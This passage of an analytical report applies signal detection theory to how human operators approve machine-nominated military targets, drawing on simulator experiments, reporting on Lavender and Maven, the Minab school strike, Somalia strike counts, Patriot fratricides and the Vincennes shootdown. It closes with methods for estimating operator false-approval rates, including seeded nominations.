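Other experiments with cadets concern moral choices more than identification. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then posed a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. About 48% changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths, and the rate was almost the same for both advisers. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*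 (2025), cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, and the behaviour of an AI working with them influenced their decisions. Neither dilemma had a correct answer, so H and F cannot be calculated.

### Untested conditions

None of these experiments tested how raising the request rate affects acceptance. The aircraft task used time limits of 10 and 7 seconds, but these varied along with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time pressure can't be isolated. The earlier time-pressure experiments isolated that effect, mostly with luggage, faces or medical images. Simulated drone missions have varied the operator's load.

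The sessions were also short. Holbrook and colleagues' participants made 12 identifications, the aircraft groups made ten, and half of the cadets finished the whole survey within 12 minutes. Nobody had time to tire or to build up trust through a long run of correct advice. About half of the advice was wrong, whereas an operator might work through a queue in which 90% of nominations are valid. People shift towards approving when errors are rare, and that shift had no chance to develop in these experiments.

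None of the participants were officers doing their own job. The students and online volunteers had no relevant training, and the cadets would have needed at least a commission before doing such work. The Israeli participants were military personnel using a realistic interface, but their decisions had no consequences. People who know their judgement is being studied may also take more care than they would on an ordinary shift, and so appear less willing to follow a machine than they usually are.

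## Simulated drone missions with strike approvals under rising load

Participants in simulated drone missions approve strikes while doing several other jobs, whereas people in the experiments on machine advice made one decision at a time. Experimenters can raise the load by adding more of those other jobs or speeding up the mission.

### The weapon-release task

ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy) is a simulation used in US Air Force research, in which one person supervises four drones. For *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a University of Central Florida dissertation, Lin (2017) had 101 students run it for an hour. One of their main jobs was to authorise weapon release. They saw a blurred picture of hostile and allied tanks, which differed slightly in body width and barrel length. Software marked the tanks it classed as hostile and recommended "Authorize"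 or "Do Not Authorize". The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The software was right 80% of the time.

In the other main job, students counted the diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols on an image. They had 30 seconds for each image and software that was also right 80% of the time. Their side jobs included comparing pairs of digits, listening for a call sign and answering questions in a chat window.

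Lin raised the load from 6 tasks a minute to 14 by making the side jobs more frequent. Weapon requests came equally often at both loads, so the experiment tested the effect of other work competing for an operator's attention, not the effect of more strike requests.

### When a request expires

If a busy operator does not answer a request before it expires, the system needs a rule for what to do. Under a consent rule ("management by consent" in this literature), the system acts only if the operator agrees, so an expired request counts as a rejection. Under a veto rule ("management by exception"), the system acts unless the operator objects, so an expired request counts as an approval.

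Suppose that a share e of nominations expires, regardless of validity, and that the operator handles the rest with rates H₀ and F₀. Under a consent rule, the overall rates are

H = (1 − e)H₀

F = (1 − e)F₀

A veto rule adds e to both, as happens when an operator approves nominations unseen. The table applies this to the operator with H₀ = 0.95 and F₀ = 0.30. As before, 90 of the 100 nominations are valid.

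| | H | F | d′ | c | Valid targets approved | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answered | 0.95 | 0.30 | 2.17 | −0.56 | 85.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% expire, consent rule | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% expire, veto rule | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.90 | −0.80 | 86.4 | 4.4 |

As with skipped inspections, an analyst who ignored expiry would wrongly conclude that sensitivity had fallen. The operator would also seem stricter under the consent rule and more lenient under the veto rule.

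In this example, the consent rule prevents two false approvals but loses 18 valid targets. It is the better rule if K, the harm of a false approval divided by the harm of a wrong rejection, is above 9. This threshold equals the odds that a nomination is valid, which are 9 to 1.

Half of Lin's students worked under each rule. The veto rule in ALOA differs slightly from the one in the example because the software can also recommend against a strike. When a request expired, the software followed its own recommendation.

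### Agreement and accuracy under load

The students agreed with the software less often when they were busier, and they left about twice as many weapon requests unopened.

| Weapon-release task | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | about 78% | about 73% |
| Agreement with the software | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Requests never opened, per student | about 6 | 12 |

In the diamond task, agreement hardly changed and accuracy fell by about 3 points, an estimate based on published averages and effect sizes.

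In the journal version, *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) had expected the opposite. They reasoned that if attention is limited and the software is fairly reliable, busy people should save effort by following it more. Students would have been right 80% of the time if they had always followed it, which is more often than they were at either load.

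Some of the drop in agreement may come from the way Lin calculated it. Under the consent rule, an expired request stayed in the total but counted as neither agreement nor a correct decision. Agreement could therefore fall without anyone overruling the software more often. Lin reported unopened requests as a count, so the size of this effect depends on how many requests there were. If the number left unopened rose equally under both rules, expiry would explain about half of the drop with 100 requests and nearly all of it with 50.

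Some evidence suggests that busy students did overrule the software more. At high load, the more conscientious students left fewer weapon requests unopened but agreed with the software less (conscientiousness and agreement had a correlation of −0.37), so expired requests can't explain their lower agreement. Lin and colleagues think these students were taking charge personally.

Students' self-reported trust in the weapon-release software barely predicted how often they agreed with it, with a correlation of 0.09.

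Agreement across both tasks was slightly higher under the veto rule (75.6%) than under the consent rule (72.8%). Expired requests lowered the figure only under the consent rule, so the gap may not reflect a difference in how students treated the advice. Students also left more requests unopened under the veto rule, averaging 7.1 per task compared with 5.1. Skipping requests would be sensible if they knew that the software would handle the ones they skipped and was usually right.

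### What the published figures leave out

When a decision has two possible answers and every request gets one, accuracy and agreement together reveal how often people followed good and bad advice. Let r be the share of recommendations that are correct, A the person's accuracy and G the rate of agreement. Then

share of correct recommendations followed = (A + G − 1 + r)/(2r)

share of incorrect recommendations followed = ½ + (G − A)/[2(1 − r)]

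For the weapon task, these formulas suggest that students followed about 83% of correct recommendations at low load and 77% at high load, but about 44% of incorrect ones at both. If accepting correct advice counts as a hit, d′ falls from about 1.1 to 0.9 and c rises from about −0.4 to −0.3. By these estimates, busy students were no more likely to accept the software's mistakes, but they benefited less from its correct advice. However, expired requests would produce much the same pattern, because each one lowers both accuracy and agreement, as overruling a correct recommendation does.

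This d′ measures how well students distinguished good advice from bad, not valid strikes from invalid ones. Lin's scoring counts agreement with a correct recommendation as a "hit" even when the recommendation was "Do Not Authorize". Calculating H and F for strikes would require separate counts for valid and invalid requests.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 requests are valid, and that the software is right on 40 of the valid ones and 40 of the invalid ones. An operator overrules 16 correct recommendations and follows 8 incorrect ones, which gives an accuracy of 76% and an agreement rate of 72%, close to the students' averages. If all 24 mistakes are authorisations of invalid strikes, H is 1 and F is 0.48. If all 24 are refusals of valid strikes, H is 0.52 and F is 0. Accuracy and agreement are the same in both cases, so the two published percentages are not enough to determine how many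 invalid strikes were authorised.

Lin's accuracy score also counts every expired request under the consent rule as an error. In a real operation under that rule, if a request to strike an allied tank expired, the result would be correct even if the operator never looked at the request.

### Two hours with little to do

The same research group later tested 131 students in a two-hour version of ALOA with about two tasks a minute. A weapon request came every two minutes on average, again with a 20-second limit. All the students worked under the consent rule. The software was right 60% of the time for one group of students and 86.7% of the time for the other.

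With the less accurate software, students' accuracy on weapon requests held up for the first 45 minutes, was lower for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more accurate software, the main decline lasted only half an hour. Accuracy declined later than it does in most laboratory vigilance tasks. The recovery may have come from a final effort, since students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes.

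Students agreed with the software on weapon requests less often as the two hours went on, especially when the software was less accurate. The researchers had predicted that tired students would rely on it more. They suggest that checking the software's advice felt like one more task, which tired students dropped. But ignoring software that was right 86.7% of the time would be a poor way to save effort.

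The timing of these changes is uncertain. Each 15-minute period had only seven to nine weapon requests, so a few hard pictures could be mistaken for a lapse. Students also left more requests unopened after the first 45 minutes, which may have contributed to the decline in agreement. The group's graphs of accuracy and agreement over time do not separate valid from invalid strikes, so it is impossible to tell whether tired students authorised more strikes or fewer.

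### Faster missions and automatic firing

An earlier experiment at MIT recorded attacks on the wrong targets separately. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a 2005 report for Boeing, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had 12 people supervise four armed drones. Nine of the participants were Air Force officers or in officer training. Each person flew two half-hour missions with 19 targets and a 20-second window to fire at each. The plan changed 7 times in the slower mission and 13 times in the faster one.

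Mitchell and colleagues gave each operator one of four levels of support. The "manual" level listed targets and times in a table, and the "passive" level showed them on a timeline. The "active" level also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested postponing particular targets. At these three levels, a drone fired only on the operator's command. At the "super active" level, the software gave up to 30 seconds' warning and armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action.

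Some of the changes cancelled a target, and a red message and a sound alerted operators to the cancellation. Destroying a cancelled target is a false approval. Operators did this once in the slower missions and seven times in the faster ones, a statistically significant increase.

The veto level did best on several measures. Its drones spent the least time waiting for an operator's attention, and in the faster mission its operators scored significantly higher than those at the active level. But they destroyed more cancelled targets than operators at the passive and active levels did. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to complacency, since these operators let the software fire without watching it closely.

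Operators at the manual level, who had to order every shot themselves, destroyed the most cancelled targets. They coped with their workload by scanning the displays in a fixed routine and may have fired out of habit, in which case the consent rule did not protect against wrongful attacks. But with three people at each level and eight such errors in total, the differences between levels were far from statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence for either rule.

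The effect of tempo is clearer, and the report has enough detail for a rough estimate of d′. An appendix gives the share of operators who failed to destroy each target, which averages 6% in the slower mission and 26% in the faster one. Each operator nominally had two chances to destroy a cancelled target in the slower mission and three in the faster one.

| | Slower mission | Faster mission |
|---|---|---|
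| Valid targets destroyed (H) | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Cancelled targets destroyed (F) | 1 of 24 (0.04) | 7 of 36 (0.19) |
| d′ | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| c | +0.1 | +0.1 |

By this measure, the faster tempo lowered sensitivity but did not change the criterion. The estimate is fragile because one more error in the slower mission would lower that mission's d′ to 2.9, and because the actual number of chances varied with how each mission went. The d′ is also unusual because operators had no blurred picture to interpret. Sensitivity fell because they failed to keep up with orders. They failed to destroy valid targets when a drone arrived late or they forgot to fire, and they destroyed cancelled ones when they missed a message or did not act on it.

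Overloaded operators fell behind in two ways. Some stopped attending to one drone and managed the others fairly well. One of these operators left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and the drone missed its remaining three targets. Others tried to keep all four drones going and missed deadlines with each. In the faster missions, 72% of the drones' waiting time was due to operators not realising that a drone needed them. Automatic firing removes one cause of such delays, but it also lets an attack go ahead when the operator is not paying attention.

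The active level, which warned operators about busy periods, did worst overall. It was intended to relieve overload but gave them more to do. Operators kept asking to postpone targets to smooth out the whole schedule, and neglected what was happening at that moment.

### Five-second windows

Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, shortened the time for each decision instead of adding other work. Twenty-four students checked whether software had marked the right vehicles in drone images while also handling intruding aircraft, route changes and warning lights. They had 5 or 10 seconds per image. The software was right 40% or 80% of the time, but the students were not told how reliable it was. Approval followed a veto rule, under which the system accepted the software's marks if a student did nothing.

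| | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Software right 40% of the time | 84.9% accurate | 86.0% accurate |
| Software right 80% of the time | 85.5% accurate | 77.8% accurate |

Students were significantly more accurate with the 5-second window than with the 10-second one. Liu and colleagues suggest that 10 seconds was long enough for students to lose interest. But responses averaged between 2.4 and 2.8 seconds in every condition, so the 5-second limit may not have put most students under much pressure. Each session had only ten images, so the average difference of 3.3 percentage points amounts to a third of an image per session.

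The scoring is also in doubt because Liu and colleagues write that the system may have moved on after a time-out without recording an error. If so, the results would omit the most rushed decisions, which would inflate scores most in the 5-second condition. They also report that students made few corrections when the software was right only 40% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of about 85%. Without separate counts of expired images, wrong marks that students accepted and correct marks that they changed, neither d′ nor c can be calculated.

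In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty*, Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi (2015) varied the software's reliability and how uncertain the targets were, but kept the window at 5 seconds. Both variables affected how long people took over an image, but neither significantly affected accuracy. Because the experiment didn't include a longer window for comparison, it can't show how the time limit affected performance.

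### Strike planning and the direction of the effect

In the strike-planning experiment by Boussemart and colleagues, 16 people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a complete plan that would follow the fixed rules but probably wouldn't be the best one. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, so participants had 90 seconds to start again.

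Time pressure doubled the odds of using the software more often (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), but plan quality did not change significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to lower quality, or that the increased use of the software offset its effect. The best plan under high pressure came from a participant who accepted the software's solution and then improved one pair of assignments. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been too rushed to think of it.

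| Experiment | What raised the load | Use of the software | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | More side jobs | Fell | Twice as many weapon requests unopened |
| Two-hour ALOA mission | Time on task | Fell | More requests unopened after 45 minutes |
| Mitchell and colleagues | More changes of plan | Not compared | More valid targets missed, more cancelled ones destroyed |
| Liu and colleagues | Less time per image | Not reported | Slightly higher accuracy |
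| Boussemart and colleagues | Less time to re-plan | Rose | No significant change in the plans |

The results for ALOA and strike planning may differ because the software saved more work in strike planning, where one click replaced minutes of matching by hand. In ALOA, students still had to open each request and choose an answer, so agreeing with the software took almost as many steps as overruling it, and ignoring the request took less effort than either.

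If so, busy operators will tend to do whatever takes the least work, and whether that means more or fewer approvals depends on the system's design. When ignoring a request is easiest, load reduces approvals under a consent rule and increases them under a veto rule. When a single click can approve a whole batch of targets, load could increase approvals under a consent rule too.

This is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments increased the number of strike requests or reported the share of requests that people authorised at each level of load. Extra requests would take up an operator's time, as Lin's side jobs did, but they would also give the operator more practice and more chances to see how often the software is right. Agreement with the software could therefore rise or fall.

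## What reports from combat show and leave unknown

Reports from real operations usually give the number of targets struck and civilians killed. To calculate the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), an analyst also needs to know which nominations operators rejected, and whether each approved or rejected nomination was a valid target. Armed forces rarely publish this information. The available figures tend to cover one part of the problem, such as how often the software is wrong or how long an officer spends reviewing a nomination.

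### Lavender and the 10% error rate

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), which relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking its reasons or the raw intelligence. The article reports that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man, and that the army knew that about 10% of the marks were errors.

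The army got that figure by manually checking several hundred randomly chosen nominations before it authorised wide use of the lists. It therefore estimates 1 − π, the invalid share of the software's nominations. If officers then approved every nomination, 10% of approved targets would be invalid too. H and F would both be 1, and the approvals would show no discrimination by the officers, even if they might have told valid targets from invalid ones with more time.

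The next table compares this with two other ways of handling 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid. It assumes that ten of the invalid targets are women and that none of the valid ones are.

| Officer's check | H | F | Approved | Invalid share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects women only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 990 | 9.1% |
| As in the first worked example | 0.95 | 0.30 | 885 | 3.4% |

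The software's error rate is 10% in every row. The other figures all depend on the officer's check, and no comparable figures for Gaza have appeared.

The second row also shows that d′ can mislead. With the usual correction for a hit rate of 1, rejecting only women gives a d′ of about 2.0, close to the third-row officer's 2.17, but lets through three times as many invalid targets. The formula for d′ assumes evidence that varies smoothly, while this check catches one obvious kind of error and misses the rest. F is much more informative than d′ for a check like this.

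An officer who spends twenty seconds checking only that the target is male learns almost nothing about whether he is a fighter, and spending an hour on the same check would not help. Twenty seconds is not obviously too short for a decision, since participants in many of the earlier experiments had less time and the median mammogram decision took 36 seconds.

The time available for each mark also depended on staffing. Reviewing 37,000 marks at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks for one full-time officer. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or four weeks for 40 officers.

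The Israeli military disputes the account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it said that the computer's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't show that the examinations took place, but the six officers may not be typical of the army. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that people inside the military had disagreed about whether machine recommendations received enough scrutiny. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were reluctant to follow software, but they were not working through a wartime queue.

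The share of nominations that officers rejected would help in estimating F, the proportion of invalid nominations they approved. An approval rate usually does little to narrow the range of F, but a very high one sets a minimum. If 10% of nominations were invalid and officers approved 99% of all nominations, then F was at least 0.90, even if every rejection was correct.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

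The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The wiki-style site doc.surf gives a US military figure of 6,000 for the first two weeks. Both totals average about 430 targets a day, less than half the number struck on the first day.

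Calculating a request rate from these numbers would require knowing how many people shared the work and how many nominations they rejected. A single reviewer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 reviewers working around the clock would have 29 minutes. Many of the approvals must also have come earlier, because human reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

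An approval rate can't reliably be inferred from The Decoder's report that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Comparing that figure with the number of strikes would put approvals near 100%, but the suggested targets and the targets struck need not overlap, since the strikes include Israeli ones and many targets came from older plans. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

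*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have also stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. These statements are compatible if the software recommends and a person approves. They establish that people approved recommendations, but not whether those people could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

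Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This is a claim about sensitivity under load, but no published hit or false-approval rates are available to test it.

According to Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since. A single accuracy figure also combines hits with correct rejections, and spotting an object in an image is a different task from knowing what a building is used for.

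### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The United States has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but as of late October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

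An invalid target was approved because US records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite analysis by Amnesty International, which found that the school had been inside the Guard's compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody involved in the strike saw the note, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) recounts that three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

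Accounts differ on whether software nominated the school. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed human analysts and a target list the US had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. In October, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some US Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. This later account comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the review's findings are available only through such second-hand reports.

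Both accounts could be true. If the old list fed Maven, the software would have repeated an error that people had made years before. The Yeshiva World cites Pentagon officials who say Maven can't correct outdated entries in the military's master databases. The nomination error would then have come from the old list, not from image recognition.

The software and the reviewers apparently relied on the same record, which matters more for detection theory than how the error arose. As in the earlier calculations with correlated evidence, an inspection adds little when it draws on the same source as the software. A reviewer who opened the file would have seen a Guard facility where the list said there was one. Albergotti reports that reviewers had little reason to doubt the label without comparing new and old satellite photographs. An internet search might have saved the school, but more time with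 the same file would have made no difference.

The claim that staff trusted Maven too much suggests a different explanation, that their criterion for approval was so low that they did not look for contrary evidence. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it. Both could be right, since people who trust a recommendation have less reason to seek out a second source.

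The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure of target verification. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This finding concerns the duty to gather evidence, so reviewers may still have competently judged the evidence they had.

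One known false approval also isn't enough to calculate the false-approval rate, F. If it was the only one approved out of 100 invalid nominations for that day, F was 1%, but if there were only two invalid nominations, F was 50%. Other false approvals may have gone unnoticed because the strikes hit empty buildings or killed people who had no one to document their deaths.

### Somalia before and after Maven

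Counts that cover years of strikes might avoid the problem of relying on one disaster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

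Total deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Even if deaths were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Deaths in Somalia were not independent, because a single strike can kill a whole family, so the evidence for any change in the rate is even weaker.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump approved looser rules that exempted strikes in parts of Somalia from the near-certainty standard. President Obama had launched 48 strikes there in eight years, while Trump launched 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. If the sources count strikes in the same way, about three quarters of those before Maven took place under Obama's rules. An order that loosens the standard lowers the criterion, which could increase strikes and civilian deaths even without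 the software.

Civilian deaths are also a poor measure of false approvals. An attack on a valid target can kill people nearby, and a man killed because he was wrongly identified may never be counted as a civilian if he is recorded as a fighter. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret. Even the total number of US strikes is uncertain. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, Airwars uses broad criteria that risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States.

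Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Intercept's headline for the same investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gets the order of events right, but the figures can't show that AI caused the rise. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be much more informative.

The investigation also describes one case in Syria that more closely resembles machine nomination. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the commander falsely approved a target that nobody would have considered without the software.

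### Patriot and Vincennes

Older cases are better documented, because the victims were allies or airline passengers and official inquiries published their findings. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

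Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had only ordered the launchers to a ready status, but the system fired because it was in automatic mode. If so, the crew accepted the wrong classification, but the launch needed no further approval.

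A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, so H was 1 for those missiles. The units also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements were false approvals. F is unknown because it also depends on how often crews saw a false missile label and held fire.

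The task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once. Crews who trained mainly against real threats would not have learned to expect this. But a wrong rejection could also have been disastrous, which makes K, the ratio of the harm from a false approval to the harm from a wrong rejection, lower than in most targeting. If the system had labelled only those 11 tracks as missiles, firing at all of them would have minimised expected loss as long as shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

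On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a descending F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

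In most of the experiments on machine advice, the airliner error would count as rejecting correct advice, and more trust in the machine might have prevented it. The Tornado error would count as accepting incorrect advice, so less trust might have helped. In the airliner case, however, Aegis supplied data and did not recommend whether to fire.

The Vincennes' captain also had reason to fear a wrong rejection. A year earlier, the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 of its crew. That risk would justify a lower criterion for firing, but it can't explain why members of his crew saw a climbing aircraft as a descending one. The captain of another frigate, the USS Sides, was following the same airliner and judged it no threat. He wasn't in a gun battle, so he may have required stronger evidence, or his crew may have read the same evidence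 more accurately.

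## Estimating sensitivity when the truth about targets is unknown

Even complete approval logs would not reveal how well operators discriminate. A log gives the approval rate, A, which depends on three unknowns:

A = πH + (1 − π)F

Post-strike assessment adds some information. After an attack, analysts study video and other intelligence to judge what the weapon hit. If their judgements are correct, they provide V, the share of approved nominations that were valid. The approvals then split into two parts:

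πH = AV

(1 − π)F = A(1 − V)

These are two equations for three unknowns, so the analyst still needs a value for π. Suppose that operators approve 95% of nominations and that 93% of the approved ones turn out to be valid. The table shows what these rates imply for different values of π.

| Assumed π | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.885 | 0.998 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
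| 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Raising π, the proportion of nominations in the whole queue that are valid, from 0.90 to 0.92 halves the estimated d′. When π equals V, the proportion of approved nominations that are valid, the operators are not distinguishing valid nominations from invalid ones.

All the uncertainty comes from the 5% of nominations that operators rejected. If all of these were invalid, π is 0.8835 and H is 1; if all were valid, π is 0.9335 and F is 1. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for AI agents that pass selected items to a human assessor. The assessor's verdicts show how many of the passed items are good, but give only a minimum for the share of all good items that the agents found.

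In this example, H must be at least 0.946 and F at least 0.57. An armed force could therefore learn from its own records that its operators approve more than half of invalid nominations, even if it could not calculate d′.

A test of the software could estimate π, but it would have to be large. If 90% of 300 randomly chosen nominations were found valid, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and the resulting interval would include every possible value of π in the example. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 nominations.

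### Errors in post-strike assessment

V is itself uncertain because assessors usually see the target from above and only briefly. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, reviewed more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties. The assessors relied almost entirely on video that often lasted only seconds or minutes, and smoke or buildings could hide the victims. They visited the strike site in only one case. On the ground, the New York Times verified nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the US-led coalition had acknowledged for the same incidents.

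Crews record the footage to find out whether the weapon worked against the enemy, and nobody routinely looks for civilians unless someone alleges that they were harmed. A senior official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target.

Some of the cases also provide evidence about whether the target itself was valid. In one, planners called off a strike on a house in Iraq after seeing three children on the roof. The next day they reclassified the house from Islamic State sleeping quarters to a weapons factory, and the attack went ahead. Reviewers of the video saw one possible child. The New York Times investigated on the ground and found that twelve civilians had died, that there was no sign of an Islamic State target, and that Islamic State quarters across the street were undamaged. Judged from the video alone, the case would have counted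 as a valid approval with one possible civilian casualty.

The first verdict on a strike can be completely wrong. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon at first concluded that the strike had killed militants preparing a bomb attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, found that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm. It cites a military review in which reports from outside the armed forces accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. Records were also hard to reach. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes one damage assessment on a classified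 network that the responsible officials could not access, and an official who had to fly to another country to watch a video.

The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity for this work. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 it ended its programme for mitigating civilian harm. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

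When assessors miss errors, operators look better than they are. If assessors in the example recorded half of the invalid targets as valid, the true V would be 0.86 instead of 0.93, and F would be at least 0.73 instead of 0.57. Assessors who start from the same file as the operator are especially likely to miss the errors the operator missed.

### Seeded nominations

An armed force can estimate sensitivity without knowing the truth about real targets by inserting nominations whose validity it already knows. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites similar practices in other industries. Software testers plant faults in code, and nuclear plants test reactor operators on simulated emergencies.

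The closest equivalent is the fictional threats shown to airport screeners, which Meuter and Lacherez studied. Threat image projection usually adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

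*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected items were also more likely to catch real ones, with the odds rising by almost half for each standard deviation increase in the projection score.

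But the projected items were easier to detect. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. By analogy, seeded nominations might be more useful for identifying which operators or shifts perform worse than for estimating the true false-approval rate.

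The number of seeded nominations limits the precision of the estimates. If operators approve 9 of 60 seeded invalid nominations, the estimated F is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. If an operator handles 240 nominations a shift, 3% of them are seeded, and half of the seeded ones are invalid, the operator would take about 17 shifts to see 60 seeded invalid nominations.

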